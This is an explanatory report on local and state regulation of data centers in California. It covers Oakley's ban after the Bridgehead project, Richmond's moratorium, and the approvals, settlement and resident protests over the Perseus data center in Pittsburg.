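California's Energy Commission licenses power plants that burn fuel and can produce 50 MW or more. It treats all the backup generators at a data center as one plant, so a large data center can need the commission's permission even though its generators seldom run. Between 50 and 100 MW, the developer can ask for an exemption, which the commission may grant if it finds that the generators would do no substantial harm to the environment or energy supplies. If the exemption is granted, the city and the Air District issue the permits. Above 100 MW there is no exemption, and the commission licenses the generators. It can override local rules to do so, but only for the generators, so the city still decides whether to approve the data center building.

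When STACK Infrastructure applied for the exemption for Trade Zone Park, a data center complex in San José, the Energy Commission became the lead agency for the environmental review instead of the city, according to CEQAnet's *STACK Trade Zone Park* (2023), an entry in the state's database of environmental reviews. Perseus, at 96 MW, would fall just under the exemption's upper limit, because the commission has generally counted the load that the generators can serve rather than their combined capacity.

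The Air District issues permits for the engines. It estimates the cancer risk to neighbors and normally refuses a project that would add more than 10 cases per million people exposed, or 6 per million in communities it classifies as overburdened. The district can make a developer install cleaner engines or test them less often, but it can't refuse a data center on the grounds that residents don't want it.

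PG&E, the electric utility for most of the county, has even less discretion. It has to serve customers who meet the state's conditions and pay for their connection, though a shortage of grid capacity can delay a project for years.

Residents can also sue under CEQA if they think a city's environmental study was inadequate. They usually have to file within 30 days after the city files notice of its approval. Someone who first hears about a data center two years later has missed the deadline, unless the project needs a new approval. A successful suit, like the one over Chevron's expansion, only sends the project back for a better study.

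### What the state changed in 2026

In 2025, California lawmakers started with proposals for statewide caps on data centers' consumption and ended up mostly with disclosure bills, according to Hanson Bridgett's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed Data Center Law Relating to Water Supply*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed even the bill on water reporting because he wanted to better understand its effects on businesses and consumers, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development*. On 21 September 2026, he signed seven data center bills.

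Some of the seven laws require developers to cover the costs of the grid and water upgrades their projects need, according to Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026). Two of the bills came out of a late compromise with Newsom that avoided a statewide moratorium, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The important laws for local power, though, are SB 887 and AB 2469.

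SB 887 closes one way for developers to avoid environmental review. Some cities and counties allow data centers "by right," meaning that staff must issue permits if the plans meet the code, with no hearing and no study under CEQA. KPBS (2026) reported that Sebastian Rucci, an Imperial County developer, was openly trying to avoid review of his project. "Our whole goal is speed," Rucci said. According to KPBS, the project could use almost twice as much electricity as the whole county did in 2024, along with 750,000 gallons of water a day.

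The signed text of SB 887 applies CEQA to permits for developing and operating a data center (GovBuddy, *SB 887*, 2026). It also stops agencies from using categorical exemptions, which excuse whole classes of projects that the state presumes to be harmless. *Proposed California Legislation Aims To Reshape Land Use Approvals For Data Centers* (Khalatian, 2026), by a lawyer at Mayer Brown, explains that an earlier draft would have required officials to use judgment on every data center, even where zoning allows one by right. The law partly answers the residents who complained that an administrator was deciding too much in Pittsburg, because it guarantees a study but not a council vote.

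SB 887 also offers faster court review to data centers that meet many conditions. Among other things, they must use recycled water and water-efficient technology or waterless cooling, sign a binding agreement to benefit nearby residents, and have enough zero-carbon storage to run at their peak for four hours. They also may not increase fossil fuel consumption in the state, a condition that would be hard to meet with dozens of diesel generators.

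AB 2469 bars a city from approving a data center until the developer has disclosed its expected water use and supply. The developer must also disclose the jobs, including their pay, how long they will last and what share of the workers live in the county. These figures would help test Miguel Alvarado's complaint that Perseus won't create real local jobs. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026), a city may still refuse a developer who has disclosed everything.

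The law covers building permits as well as earlier approvals, so it may apply to some projects that a city can no longer stop. Development agreements freeze local rules, but new state laws generally override them. A developer who already has building permits would be in a much stronger position.

AB 2170, a bill that would go further on public notice, was not among the seven. Khalatian said in April that it would give 60 days' notice to people within half a mile of many industrial projects near overburdened communities, and require cities to translate environmental documents into the languages residents speak.

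Miller (2026) reported in *Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor* that industry groups opposed the package, arguing that it unfairly singled out data centers and could discourage development. Federal pressure also favors development. *Nation-Leading Data Center Regulations Head to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, mentioned a Trump administration plan to eliminate requirements for public input on new data centers and the power plants that serve them. Padilla wrote SB 887, so he had an interest in making it look urgent. Local zoning rests on state law, so a federal override of a city's ban would probably take an act of Congress.

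### Data centers on fairgrounds

In 2026 a California company called Global Stack looked for sites where city zoning might not apply. It proposed leasing about five acres at each of 70 fairgrounds by 2030. Each lease would run for 100 years, and each site would have a small data center, a parking garage and a helicopter pad. Maxwell (2026) wrote in *Developer Eyes Cow Palace In Plan to Build Data Centers* that each site would be up to 10 MW and that eight Bay Area fairgrounds were considering the idea. The planning newsletter CP&DR also found records of talks with eight fairgrounds, but its list includes Tulare and Kings counties, which are far from the Bay Area.

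Many California fairgrounds belong to district agricultural associations, which are state bodies. A city can't normally enforce its zoning against the state on the state's own land. It is less clear whether a private tenant shares that immunity. That probably depends on how far the tenant's business serves a public purpose, which gives Global Stack a reason to stress emergency services. Its preliminary agreement with the fair in Perris, in Southern California, describes infrastructure to "address and support emergency services."

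The same argument could matter under SB 887, because the law's ban on categorical exemptions doesn't cover public safety facilities or publicly owned ones. A developer might claim that a private company's data center belongs in one of those groups, though the claim would be weak.

The state doesn't always own the land, however. San Mateo County owns its fairgrounds, so its elected supervisors would almost certainly have to approve a 100-year lease, according to an opinion column in the San Mateo Daily Journal. City zoning generally doesn't bind a county on its own land either. None of this affects Oakley's, Richmond's or Pittsburg's rules for private land, but a state district runs Contra Costa's fairgrounds in Antioch.

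Residents who object to a data center on state land have to persuade a fair board. The governor appoints the board's members, so voters can't remove them. Ramirez (2026) reported in *Residents Speak Out Against Global Stack Agreement At SoCal Fair Board Meeting* that more than a hundred people came to the Perris board's September meeting. The board listened to them but had too few members present to act. The Global Stack agreement isn't binding, and the fair's chief executive described the data center as about the size of a storage container.

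Persuasion has worked elsewhere. A fairgrounds committee in Calistoga rejected the idea of a data center after residents raised noise and pollution. In October, the state fairgrounds in Santa Barbara announced that it would not consider a data center proposal it had received (Gillies, 2026, *Earl Warren Showgrounds Leadership Rejects Data Center Proposal*). The San Mateo column found no public lease, permit or formal application from Global Stack anywhere in the state.

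### Are moratoriums a good idea?

By July 2026 at least 100 local governments in the United States had paused data centers. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) accepted that a pause can give a community time to decide what it wants or negotiate benefits. But the think tank argued that pauses accomplish little unless officials use them to gather data, make companies disclose more and bring residents and industry together. Pauses don't affect projects already under way or reduce the demand for computing. Brookings worried more about permanent bans, which it thought could damage the digital economy if drafted too broadly. Newsom had similarly said in May that refusing to build data centers would not slow the technology down, according to GovTech.

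The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, had already made the opposite case. Its *Bans and Moratoriums* presents both as legitimate tools for communities facing a rapid buildout under permissive rules. It recommends that a moratorium last at least 180 days to give residents time to learn about the issue and take part. California's 45-day limit is much shorter, though a council can vote to extend it. The institute's favored example is Groton, Connecticut, which paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and then banned only those larger than 12,500.

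Brookings' point about national demand is true but is a weak objection to a city council's decision, because a council's job is to decide what gets built in its own town. Oakley's council can protect its residents from generator exhaust without reducing the world's use of AI. The complaint about wasted pauses is more serious, because California requires a council to intend a study and to issue a report but sets no standard for either. On the night Oakley adopted its moratorium, before any study, council member Shannon Shaw said she did not want data centers to come in. A council is entitled to that view, and holding it early doesn't make a ban unlawful. But any residents who wanted an open inquiry into which data centers, if any, the city could accept had reason to doubt they would get one.

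Both sides recognize that local action has a limit. The AI Now Institute says developers who meet resistance may move to a neighboring place with weaker rules. It cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it would affect the same air and water. The institute proposes a statewide or national moratorium, which California's legislature has so far avoided. Without one, a ban in Oakley could make land in Antioch or Pittsburg, which already have more heavy industry, more attractive to developers.

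## How did Oakley and Richmond come to halt data centers?

Oakley's city council passed a moratorium on data centers after a developer listed them among the things it might build near a residential neighborhood. Richmond's council passed one even though no developer had proposed a data center there. Residents pushed for the moratoriums for different reasons in each city, and refineries seem to have mattered only in Richmond.

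### A vineyard in Oakley

The Bridgehead Industrial Project would replace a 164-acre vineyard in northwest Oakley with ten warehouses and light industrial buildings, the largest of them 936,680 square feet. The site is near houses in the Vintage Parkway neighborhood and Big Break Regional Shoreline, a park on the Delta. The Real Deal's *Bottoms up* (2026) described the project as the city's largest industrial project ever. Fred Cline, of the wine company Cline Family Cellars, owns the vineyard, and JB2 Partners would develop it over six to ten years. According to Local News Matters, a nonprofit newsroom, Cline's daughter Hilary told the city's planning commission that the vines were at the end of their lives and that demand for wine had dropped, especially for the Zinfandel the family grows there.

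The developer had no tenants yet and applied for permission for almost any use that might fill the buildings, including data centers, parcel sorting, manufacturing and battery storage. Residents had heard rumors of a data center for nearly a year before the agenda for the planning commission's 20 January 2026 meeting confirmed that the plan allowed one. According to Contra Costa News' *Oakley Planning Commission Set to Talk Bridgehead Industrial Project* (2026), data centers could make up to 16% of the project. If that referred to floor space, it would be about 500,000 square feet, roughly 40% more than the Perseus building in Pittsburg.

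At the meeting, Ken Strelo, Oakley's community development director, took issue with a flyer urging people to stop "the AI center next to Vintage Parkway." GovTech's *Bay Area Planners OK Industrial Project, Adding Rules for Data Center Use* reports that Strelo said nobody was proposing one, although somebody might someday. He was right, but residents still had good reason to object early because the plan, as first written, made data centers a permitted use. A tenant could probably have installed one without another public hearing.

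The missing tenants also made the project hard to study. Mike Oravec, a Scout leader who teaches children at Big Break, told the commissioners that the environmental impact report might not cover everything the new zoning would allow. Some commissioners asked how much electricity the project would need and whether the grid could supply it. Strelo replied that if the city required a special permit for data centers, it could check this when someone applied. CBE had beaten Chevron in 2010 on a related point, that Richmond's study never made clear what the expanded refinery could do.

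The commission voted 3 to 2 to recommend the project, on the condition that any data center obtain a conditional use permit, which requires its own public hearing. Commissioner Sean Ireland called this a good balancing act, according to Contra Costa News' *Split Vote Oakley Planning Commission Makes Recommendation on Bridgehead Industrial Project* (2026). Yared Oliveros, who voted no, wanted less "cookie cutter" buildings beside the shoreline. The landowner accepted the permit condition on 9 February.

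### What the neighbors feared

The compromise didn't satisfy the people living nearest. A day after the commission's vote, resident Karen Decou started a petition against data centers on the site. Decou (2026) wrote in *Halt data center development on Big Break Rd in Oakley, CA* of living 200 yards away and fearing bad air, noise, illness and lower property values. The petition gathered at least 1,482 signatures, about one for every 29 Oakley residents. But the petition site appears to count only 233 of the signers as constituents of the city's council members, so much of the support may have come from outside Oakley.

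In the petition, Decou wrote that a data center would spoil a neighborhood that "until now, has enjoyed clean air and quiet surroundings." The petition doesn't mention refineries. Activists in Richmond make nearly the opposite argument, with CBE saying that people who already breathe polluted air shouldn't have to breathe more of it. Each argument may suit its place, but residents who say their air is clean can't also claim a cumulative burden of pollution. Decou asked officials to find a location farther from homes but didn't suggest one.

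Other residents worried about traffic, tree removal, and whether local water and sewer systems could cope. Jasper Willowbrook told the commission that data centers might draw on the Delta, which farmers also depend on. Darrow reports in *Oakley approves controversial industrial project near shoreline after public debate* that Willowbrook lives within a quarter of a mile of the vineyard and expected a view of parking lots, buildings and trucks. Holley Bishop, a beekeeper, had lost every hive within two weeks of an earlier construction project. "We need jobs. Jobs are amazing, but you can't work if you're sick," Bishop told the city council in March.

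None of the speakers quoted by Contra Costa News and Local News Matters brought up refineries. Some talked about wealth and power, which was the closest Oakley's debate came to Richmond's. David Bonson told the council that the Clines, who live in Sonoma, would get richer while their neighbors in Oakley couldn't sell their homes. "A vote no is a vote for us," he said, according to Local News Matters. Oakley is better off than Richmond or Pittsburg, but Bonson was comparing it with Sonoma.

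### How the developer got its approval

The council heard the project on 10 March. More than 80 people signed up to speak, many of them union members who wanted the construction work, Local News Matters reported. City staff expected 2,700 construction jobs and about 2,000 permanent ones. Consultants estimated that the finished project would add a net $1.1 million to $1.4 million a year to the city's general fund. Chris Palomo, an organizer with the carpenters' union, said many of the workers lived in Oakley, but several residents doubted that the union members in the room lived there.

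Then Jason Bennett of JB2 asked the council to remove data centers from the application. He said they had never been the firm's main strategy and that it hadn't fully looked into bringing in the infrastructure they would need. Contra Costa News' *With Data Centers Removed, Oakley Approves Bridgehead Industrial Project* (2026) describes several council members as relieved.

The developer gave up little by dropping data centers, and the project may have needed that concession to pass. Council member Shannon Shaw said that data centers had been "a no-go" and that dropping them made the decision much easier. George Fuller voted against the project even without them. If Shaw had also opposed it, the developer would have needed all three remaining members, including Mayor Hugh Henderson, who was uneasy about how much was still unknown about data centers. Henderson asked that the resolution explicitly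 state that the project would include none. The council approved the project 4 to 1 at around midnight, while union members clapped and some residents booed.

Fuller called the project an "environmental cesspool" and accused colleagues of favoring privileged landowners. His more careful objection was about the environmental impact report, which found three "significant and unavoidable" effects: the loss of prime farmland, a conflict with regional air quality plans, and more air pollution. *Bridgehead Industrial Project* (2026), the notice that the City of Oakley later filed with the state, confirms that the project will do significant harm. It also records that the council adopted a statement of overriding considerations, the formal finding California requires when a city decides that a project's benefits outweigh harm it can't avoid.

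The other members responded to Fuller. Anissa Williams pointed out that the Clines had bought the land in 1982, before Vintage Parkway existed, and said that people should check the zoning around a house before they buy it. The site was zoned for heavy industry when the county controlled it. Shaw told the audience that a no vote wouldn't save the vineyard. The southern part of the site already had approval for about 690,000 square feet of stores, which would bring more traffic at peak hours. Vice Mayor Aaron Meadows loved the project because it would let families live and work in the same town.

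Still, on the same night that the council turned down data centers, whose pollution nobody had estimated, it approved ten buildings that would make the air worse, according to the city's own study. Environmental justice groups elsewhere in California have fought warehouses because they attract diesel trucks every day. One such group, the Golden State Environmental Justice Alliance, had objected to Bridgehead but withdrew, saying the developer had addressed its concerns. Another group, Advocates for the Environment, withdrew after reaching an agreement with the developer.

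Air pollution does not seem to have decided the matter for Oakley's council. The members who spoke about data centers cited their constituents' opposition and the number of unknowns, and they accepted the warehouses mainly for the jobs. Residents had more worries, and some wanted neither data centers nor warehouses. Sharon Kuykendall, who had threatened a class action lawsuit during the hearing, asked afterwards, "Why do we have to build, build, build?"

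The timing of Bennett's request also mattered because the approvals included a development agreement. If data centers had stayed in the plan, even as a use that needed a permit, the developer could have argued that the agreement exempted Oakley's biggest industrial site from a later citywide ban.

### From a pause to a ban

At the March meeting, Williams asked for a work session on whether the city would want a data center anywhere in Oakley. Contra Costa News later reported that Williams had also requested a temporary moratorium that month. The council adopted one 5–0 on 14 April.

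City staff justified the moratorium by saying that Oakley's municipal code neither defined nor regulated data centers, so the city had no rules to apply if someone proposed one. The moratorium barred the city from accepting data center applications, including any request to add data centers to an existing planned development, the type of zoning Bridgehead was getting. Derek Cole, the city attorney, compared the pause to the one that had given Oakley time to write standards for cannabis businesses.

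Fuller voted for the moratorium reluctantly. He agreed that the city needed protection, but he wanted a proper ordinance and didn't see the point of pausing first when everyone knew that data centers were coming. Contra Costa News reported that he called it a "trust" issue with City Hall and the timetable a "leap of faith." Meadows answered that anyone who disliked the 45-day limit should call a state legislator. Fuller's distrust is understandable, since the same colleagues had just approved Bridgehead over his objections. But without a pause, a developer could have applied while the city was still writing the ordinance.

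Williams, by contrast, worried that two years might not be long enough. Shaw wanted the planning commission and the council to meet jointly to speed up the work and make sure nothing could slip through. He said the aim was to "put this to bed once and for all."

On 12 May the council extended the moratorium, again by 5 to 0. The new end date was 13 April 2027, according to NoticeRegistry's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026). By then Fuller had grown more supportive of the moratorium. Contra Costa News (2026) reported him saying that 98 American communities had refused permits for data centers, that data centers used a quarter of the energy produced in Virginia, and that electric bills in New Jersey had risen 22% when they arrived. The New Jersey figure doesn't show how much of the increase data centers caused. Fuller also blamed an oligarchy of technology companies for driving the construction,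 but he asked for a set of standards, which would have let some data centers in.

The council went further in November and voted to prohibit data centers in every zoning district. KQED described the ban as passed, but a zoning ordinance needs two votes, and Focal News wrote on 30 November that the city still expected to hold the second by the end of the year. The ban would take effect 30 days after that vote, most likely in January 2027, and the moratorium covers the period until then.

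That roughly matches the schedule Cole gave in April, when he hoped to introduce an ordinance by the end of the year. The council's position changed much more than the schedule did. In March Williams was still asking whether some part of town might suit a data center. In April staff wrote of determining the "acceptable scope" of data centers and planned public workshops to help. The council could have set a size limit, like the one in Groton, Connecticut, but it chose to allow no data centers at all.

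### Richmond's slower start

Richmond's council first took up the subject on 21 April, a week after Oakley's vote. Staff asked the council for direction on drafting a moratorium, and Contra Costa News' *Richmond Set to Talk Data Center Moratorium* quotes their report at length. Staff acknowledged that data centers bring construction work, some jobs and possibly tax revenue. But they questioned the long-term value of data centers compared with other uses of the same land, because data centers take up a lot of land and electricity and employ few people. Staff also mentioned noise, drought and the city's climate goals.

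The planning department of any California city could have written most of this. In the extract, staff mention environmental justice only once, near the end, where they write that a pause would help future policies to "prioritize health equity and environmental justice," and they never mention Chevron or its refinery. But the point about land probably matters more in Richmond, because the refinery already takes up so much of the city.

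The council then went almost five months without adopting a moratorium. No developer had applied, so nothing forced it to hurry. But if the moratorium is challenged in court, a judge might ask why the city waited from April until September to address a supposedly immediate threat. Richmond could answer that the danger became clearer over the summer, as Pittsburg's residents discovered how little they could do about a project their city had already approved.

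CBE's campaign brought the matter to a vote. The group called a moratorium a first step towards a ban, and also argued that it would give the city time to study data centers and decide what protections residents needed. Those two reasons fit together awkwardly, since a group that already wants a ban has little use for a study. CBE was free to take a side in advance, but the council had to state that it was studying the question or intended to.

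That evening people cheered at a rally outside City Hall and the council adopted the 45-day moratorium, Khalid reported the next day. It was due to expire on 30 October. Focal News reported that the council extended it within weeks. If the council chose the usual first extension, Richmond's moratorium will last until 14 September 2027.

The moratorium seems to have met little resistance. An emergency ordinance needed six votes on the seven-member council, so at most one member voted against it. In Oakley the developer had the support of a landowner and several unions, but nobody in Richmond had a project to defend. CBE therefore avoided the kind of dispute over jobs that had set environmentalists against refinery workers. That could change if a developer proposes a data center and promises to hire union labor.

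### Why act before anyone applies?

Before the September vote, Richmond council member Sue Wilson said the idea that cities like Richmond will take what richer ones refuse is "just not the case anymore." Shiva Mishek of CBE said polluting industries "feel much more emboldened" to come to places like Richmond because residents are working-class, Black and brown.

If Wilson and Mishek are right about how developers think, it makes sense for a city to refuse data centers before anyone applies. A developer comparing sites can easily drop a city that has already said no. But developers spend money on land options, engineering and grid studies long before they file an application, so a city that waited for a proposal would be arguing with a company that had money at stake and perhaps a union behind it.

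Richmond has had no proposals that could test this theory, and its confidence may come partly from refinery money. The 2024 settlement with Chevron, worth $550 million over ten years, makes it easier to turn down the taxes from a data center. A poorer city without such a deal might agree with Wilson and still feel it had to accept one.

A city also has reason to act early, whatever its view of developers, because it loses much of its power over a project after approving it. A council that thinks it may want rules risks little by passing a moratorium when no project is pending, since the moratorium upsets no applicant and the council can let it lapse.

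The halt might also turn out to be a precaution against data centers that were unlikely to come. By April PG&E had received applications for 7.2 gigawatts of new data center demand across its territory, most of it around San José, according to GovTech's *Oakley Becomes First Bay Area City to Halt New Data Center Proposals*. California has about 5% of the country's data center capacity. That share could fall to 1% if developers go ahead with their plans in other states, because electricity in California is expensive and connecting to the grid takes a long time. But 7.2 gigawatts would supply 75 buildings the size of Perseus. If even a small part of that demand moved north in search of land, it would be more than Contra Costa County has ever had to consider.

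### Brentwood, and how the two cities differ

Brentwood, Oakley's neighbor to the south, may be the next city to halt data centers. On 23 June council members Faye Maloney and Jovita Mendoza jointly asked for a future discussion of an ordinance against building, expanding or operating any new data center in the city. Contra Costa News' *Brentwood to Look at Ordinance Prohibiting Data Centers* (2026) linked the request to events in Pittsburg, where hundreds of people had confronted the council a week earlier. Antioch had taken no position at that point. In late November KQED still described Brentwood as interested in regulation, so the idea hadn't yet become law.

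Brentwood's request looks more like Richmond's moratorium than Oakley's, because officials in both cities were reacting to another city's trouble. But Brentwood is a newer suburb without a refinery, and the two members asked for a prohibition from the start.

Oakley acted before Richmond and went further, which suggests that living beside a refinery was not the main reason for opposing data centers. The difference is partly one of timing, since the Bridgehead application forced Oakley's council to decide earlier, and Richmond may yet adopt a ban of its own. But Oakley's residents wanted to protect clean air and house prices, and they did not need experience of living near refineries to reach the same conclusion as CBE. Richmond's refinery history better explains why its council acted without a proposed project and why Wilson described the decision as a matter of equal treatment.

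Oakley's record also gives Wilson's argument some support. Oakley has the highest household income of the three cities and was the first to refuse data centers, and it could do so without giving up the 2,000 permanent jobs that staff expected at Bridgehead. Richmond has not yet had to turn down a developer offering jobs and tax revenue. Pittsburg's council accepted such an offer in November 2024.

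## What is planned in Pittsburg, and what has the protest changed?

Pittsburg's protesters have won a temporary halt to further data centers and a lot of information about the first one, Perseus, but they have not changed that project. The city council approved the plan behind it in November 2024, and state and city officials had also approved the building by the time hundreds of residents came to object in June 2026.

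### The building

The Perseus data center would stand on about 22 acres of the former Delta View Golf Course, near a middle school and sports courts. The California Energy Commission lists the data center at 347,740 square feet, though some news reports round this down to 300,000. AVAIO would also build a substation, a PG&E switching station, transmission lines and a yard for the 37 diesel generators. Jordan Davis, Pittsburg's director of community and economic development, wrote in an email published by Contra Costa News that the nearest residential property line is more than 400 feet away. The generators would be on the far side of the building from the houses.

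Published figures for the project's power range from 92 to 500 MW. The best figure for Perseus is 92 MW, which the proposed order in the California Energy Commission's *Backup Materials for Agenda Item No 10* (2025) gives as the data center's maximum electricity demand. The generators must be able to supply that much in a power cut. They could produce 111 MW if they all ran at once, but one serves the offices and safety systems, and about five of the others are effectively spares.

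News reports usually give 96 MW, which seems to be a slightly different estimate of the same demand. According to Maxwell, AVAIO's own figure for the first phase is 99 MW of power capacity, perhaps because the company wants a larger connection than the building needs. All three figures are just under 100 MW, the point at which the Energy Commission would have had to license the generators itself, so AVAIO had a good reason to stay below it.

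Perseus would circulate water through a sealed loop and cool it mainly with air. The EIR allowed for extra cooling in hot weather, using about 58,000 gallons a day of recycled water from Delta Diablo, the local wastewater agency. Davis wrote that AVAIO now intends to manage without spraying any equipment. City officials point out that the golf course used nearly five times as much water, but the course closed in 2018, so any water Perseus uses will add to what the site uses now. The 58,000 gallons would be less than 1% of what Delta Diablo recycles each day, and using treated wastewater wouldn't reduce anyone's drinking water.

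Davis was most emphatic about electricity, writing, "The facility does not draw from the utility that serves your home. Full stop." Perseus would indeed get its power from Pittsburg Power Company, the city's own utility, while residents buy theirs from PG&E. Davis also said the local lines wouldn't overlap. But City of Pittsburg's *Pittsburg Data Hub, AP-25-0113 (CDR Modification)* (2026) describes a connection to a PG&E power line. Perseus and the houses would both depend on the same regional grid, so they could still compete for scarce power in a severe heat wave. Residents have better protection on cost, since the city requires AVAIO to pay for about $100 million in grid upgrades.

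### The later phases

Perseus is the first of three phases in the Pittsburg Technology Park, which covers 76 acres along the Contra Costa Canal. The other two are planned only in outline. Under the city's plan, the second phase would have 368,551 square feet of buildings on 29 acres, and the third would have 392,567 square feet on 25 acres. Either could hold data centers, warehouses or factories.

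AVAIO estimates that the site could eventually expand to 500 MW. If all three phases were data centers and used as much power per square foot as Perseus, they would need only about 290 MW. Reaching 500 MW would take larger buildings or more power per square foot, which is possible because racks of AI processors use far more electricity than ordinary servers. But no agency has approved anything close to 500 MW, and a second large set of generators could bring the Energy Commission back into the process.

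At the end of November 2026, AVAIO had most of the core approvals for Perseus but still lacked a number of permits, according to Focal News. It can't start building until it has those permits.

### How Perseus got its approvals

John DeLacio, a principal at AVAIO, told the council in 2026 that after it closed the golf course in 2018, it planned to use half the property for sports fields and half for economic development.

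The city sold AVAIO the land well before approving the project. It let the company pay later, with interest, and could take the land back if the council rejected the project or AVAIO failed to pay. Davis defended the sale as a way to give the company some control of the site while it spent money on studies. The city took little financial risk, but the council then had to judge a project on land the city had already sold to the applicant. After the June meeting, Davis wrote that AVAIO would have to pay in full "very soon" or give up the purchase, so the project could still fail for reasons unrelated to the protest.

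| Date | Decision | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2018 | Close the golf course and start planning a technology park | City council |
| 4 November 2024 | Approve the park's plan, EIR and subdivision map | City council |
| 8 December 2025 | Exempt the generators from state licensing | California Energy Commission |
| 11 December 2025 | Approve the design of Perseus | City zoning administrator |
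| 12 February 2026 | Move the power connection and add wetlands | City zoning administrator |
| August 2026 | Allow grading and filling of seasonal wetlands | California Department of Fish and Wildlife |

In 2024, the council voted 5–0 for a plan that "assumed" the first phase would be a data center. People usually simplify this to say that the council approved Perseus. The plan's environmental impact report (EIR) was a program EIR, a broad study of a plan whose details may come later. Davis says it found that the required measures could prevent any significant harm.

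The state studied Perseus more closely. AVAIO's local subsidiary, Pittsburg Data Hub, LLC, submitted its *Application for Small Power Plant Exemption* (2024) to the Energy Commission in February 2024. The commission's staff studied the generators and the data center together and proposed a mitigated negative declaration. An agency can use this document, which is shorter than an EIR, when it concludes that required measures will keep every harm below the level that CEQA calls significant. The public could comment from 14 October to 13 November 2025, according to the timeline Jahani (2025) presented to the commissioners in *Small Power Plant Exemption (SPPE) for AVAIO Pittsburg Backup Generating Facility*.

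Three days after the commission granted the exemption, Pittsburg's zoning administrator, who decides some planning matters without the council, approved the building's design. Elected officials had voted on the technology park but not on the building. Speakers in June 2026 who wanted such decisions to go through the planning commission and the council were therefore describing a real case.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

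The Center for Biological Diversity, a national conservation group, sued Pittsburg on 2 December 2024, days before the deadline. It argued that the city had not properly considered greenhouse gases, water, traffic, noise and damage to wetlands and wildlife. The Center's attorney, Meredith Stevenson, said a city wouldn't let a large industrial plant move in without analyzing its effects on neighbors, and that a data center was no different.

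The Center, the city and AVAIO settled in December 2025, before the court ruled on that argument. Center for Biological Diversity's *Joint Ex Parte Application for Stay Pending Settlement* (2025) includes the full agreement. The agreement's main promises have conditions that short summaries tend to leave out.

| Subject | What AVAIO agreed to | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100% carbon-free power | It may buy renewable energy credits instead |
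| Solar panels | Cover 90% of the free roof area and of parking spaces | Not where equipment, shade or safety rules prevent it |
| Water for cooling and landscaping | Recycled water only | Unless the supply is disrupted |
| Construction equipment | Zero-emission machines or diesel engines that meet a strict state standard | The city may grant exemptions if these are unavailable |
| Noise | Insulated panels around generators, quieter fans and rooftop screens | None for these measures |
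| Local climate projects | $750,000 | Half after the first building permit, half after the building can open |

AVAIO also has to install 15 electric car chargers and survey the site for western pond turtles and burrowing owls before construction. One clause on energy efficiency requires an average "Power Usage Effectiveness of at least 1.27," but the parties presumably meant 1.27 or less. This ratio divides all the electricity a data center uses by the amount its computers use, so lower is better, and a minimum of 1.27 would permit any amount of waste.

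The agreement secured measures that the city hadn't required, and in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Agreement Secures Renewable Energy, Recycled Water for California Data Center* (2025), Stevenson presented it as proof that communities can hold data centers to a high environmental standard. But the agreement doesn't limit how many hours the diesel backup generators may run or what they may emit. Those limits depend on the city's conditions and the Air District's permits.

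The Center also agreed not to oppose the first phase of Perseus as long as AVAIO substantially complies with the agreement. It may not object in any government proceeding, support anyone else who objects, or urge its own members to object. The agreement specifically mentions referendums and moratoriums. The group that had studied the project most closely therefore couldn't help residents when they began to organize six months later. In Richmond, by contrast, opponents of Chevron's expansion had CBE's scientist and lawyers throughout.

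The Center can still fight the second and third phases, but the settlement gives it a stronger position against warehouses than against data centers. City staff agreed to recommend a resolution requiring a new EIR for any warehouse or logistics center in the park. The draft resolution doesn't cover another data center, and the city might rely partly on the 2024 study to review one.

### The June protest

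More than 300 people came to the council meeting on 15 June, according to *Hundreds show up at Pittsburg City Council meeting opposing data center development* (Tenorio Molina, 2026). Other estimates ranged from just over 200 to about 400. The speakers included teachers and leaders from the Pittsburg school district, parents, and members of Indivisible Resisters Contra Costa, a progressive group. A few people came from Concord, Martinez and Walnut Creek.

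Amhari Perkins, who started the petition that gained 13,000 signatures in a week, learned about the data center from a council member's Facebook post. "Many of us are not asking for conflict, just meaningful communication," she told the council. Keesha Johnson, a homeowner, objected to the city calling the project a technology park. "I thought I knew what a technology park was. But apparently, I didn't," she told the television station KPIX.

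Contra Costa News listed about 20 points that speakers made. Besides water, power and pollution, they worried about humming equipment, the small number of permanent jobs and the chance that taxpayers would eventually have to support the project. Several thought the land would be better used for housing or other businesses. Wolfgang Crockey, another speaker, thought people had come more because of a bad process than because of a data center.

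DeLacio said AVAIO had spent more than six years on planning and community input, but the crowd interrupted him and Mayor Dionne Adams called a recess. Tim Sbranti, who leads the county's building trades council, said its members fully supported the project. He named about a dozen agencies that had reviewed it over eight years and encouraged the city to make the information public. His remarks were a fair defense of how thoroughly officials had examined Perseus, but they also suggested that the city hadn't explained the reviews well to residents.

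Vice Mayor Angelica Lopez told the audience, "Y'all being rude as hell," and received what appeared to be a death threat during the meeting. Adams called residents' questions reasonable and promised the city would follow up. The council did not ask for a moratorium or another meeting that night.

### How much did local industry matter?

None of the points Contra Costa News listed from the June meeting was about refineries or Pittsburg's other heavy industry. The speakers talked about pollution mostly as something a data center might bring to their neighborhood, much as people in Oakley had. Some may also have had the steel mill in mind, but it doesn't seem to have been central to the protest at that stage.

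The argument about past pollution appears more clearly in the coalition Stop Pittsburg Data Center. Marifer Miranda, the member who wants the coalition to oppose every data center in the city, mentioned living between the Martinez refinery and a "Pittsburg refinery." Pittsburg has no oil refinery, and it isn't clear which plant she meant, so her remark is better evidence that she sees the area as industrial than of any particular source of pollution.

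City officials have used the same history to argue for Perseus. Davis wrote that Pittsburg had lost US Steel and the chemical company Corteva partly because of California's environmental rules, and that those rules would now make AVAIO keep its promises. He contrasted the data center with Keller Canyon, a landfill just outside the city, and with services such as detox centers that he said Pittsburg had to "shoulder for richer communities." Davis thus accepts much of the activists' complaint about how the region distributes its burdens, but he doesn't consider a data center one of those burdens.

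### The city's answers

The day after the meeting, the city announced that Perseus would return to a council agenda. City manager Darin Gale later promised a public workshop. The city reorganized its information into a web page, *AVAIO Data Center*, with the environmental documents, a record of approvals and answers to the questions people had asked in June. It also arranged an online session and invited residents to send questions in advance (Prickett-Morgan, 2026, *Pittsburg will host virtual engagement session on data centers*).

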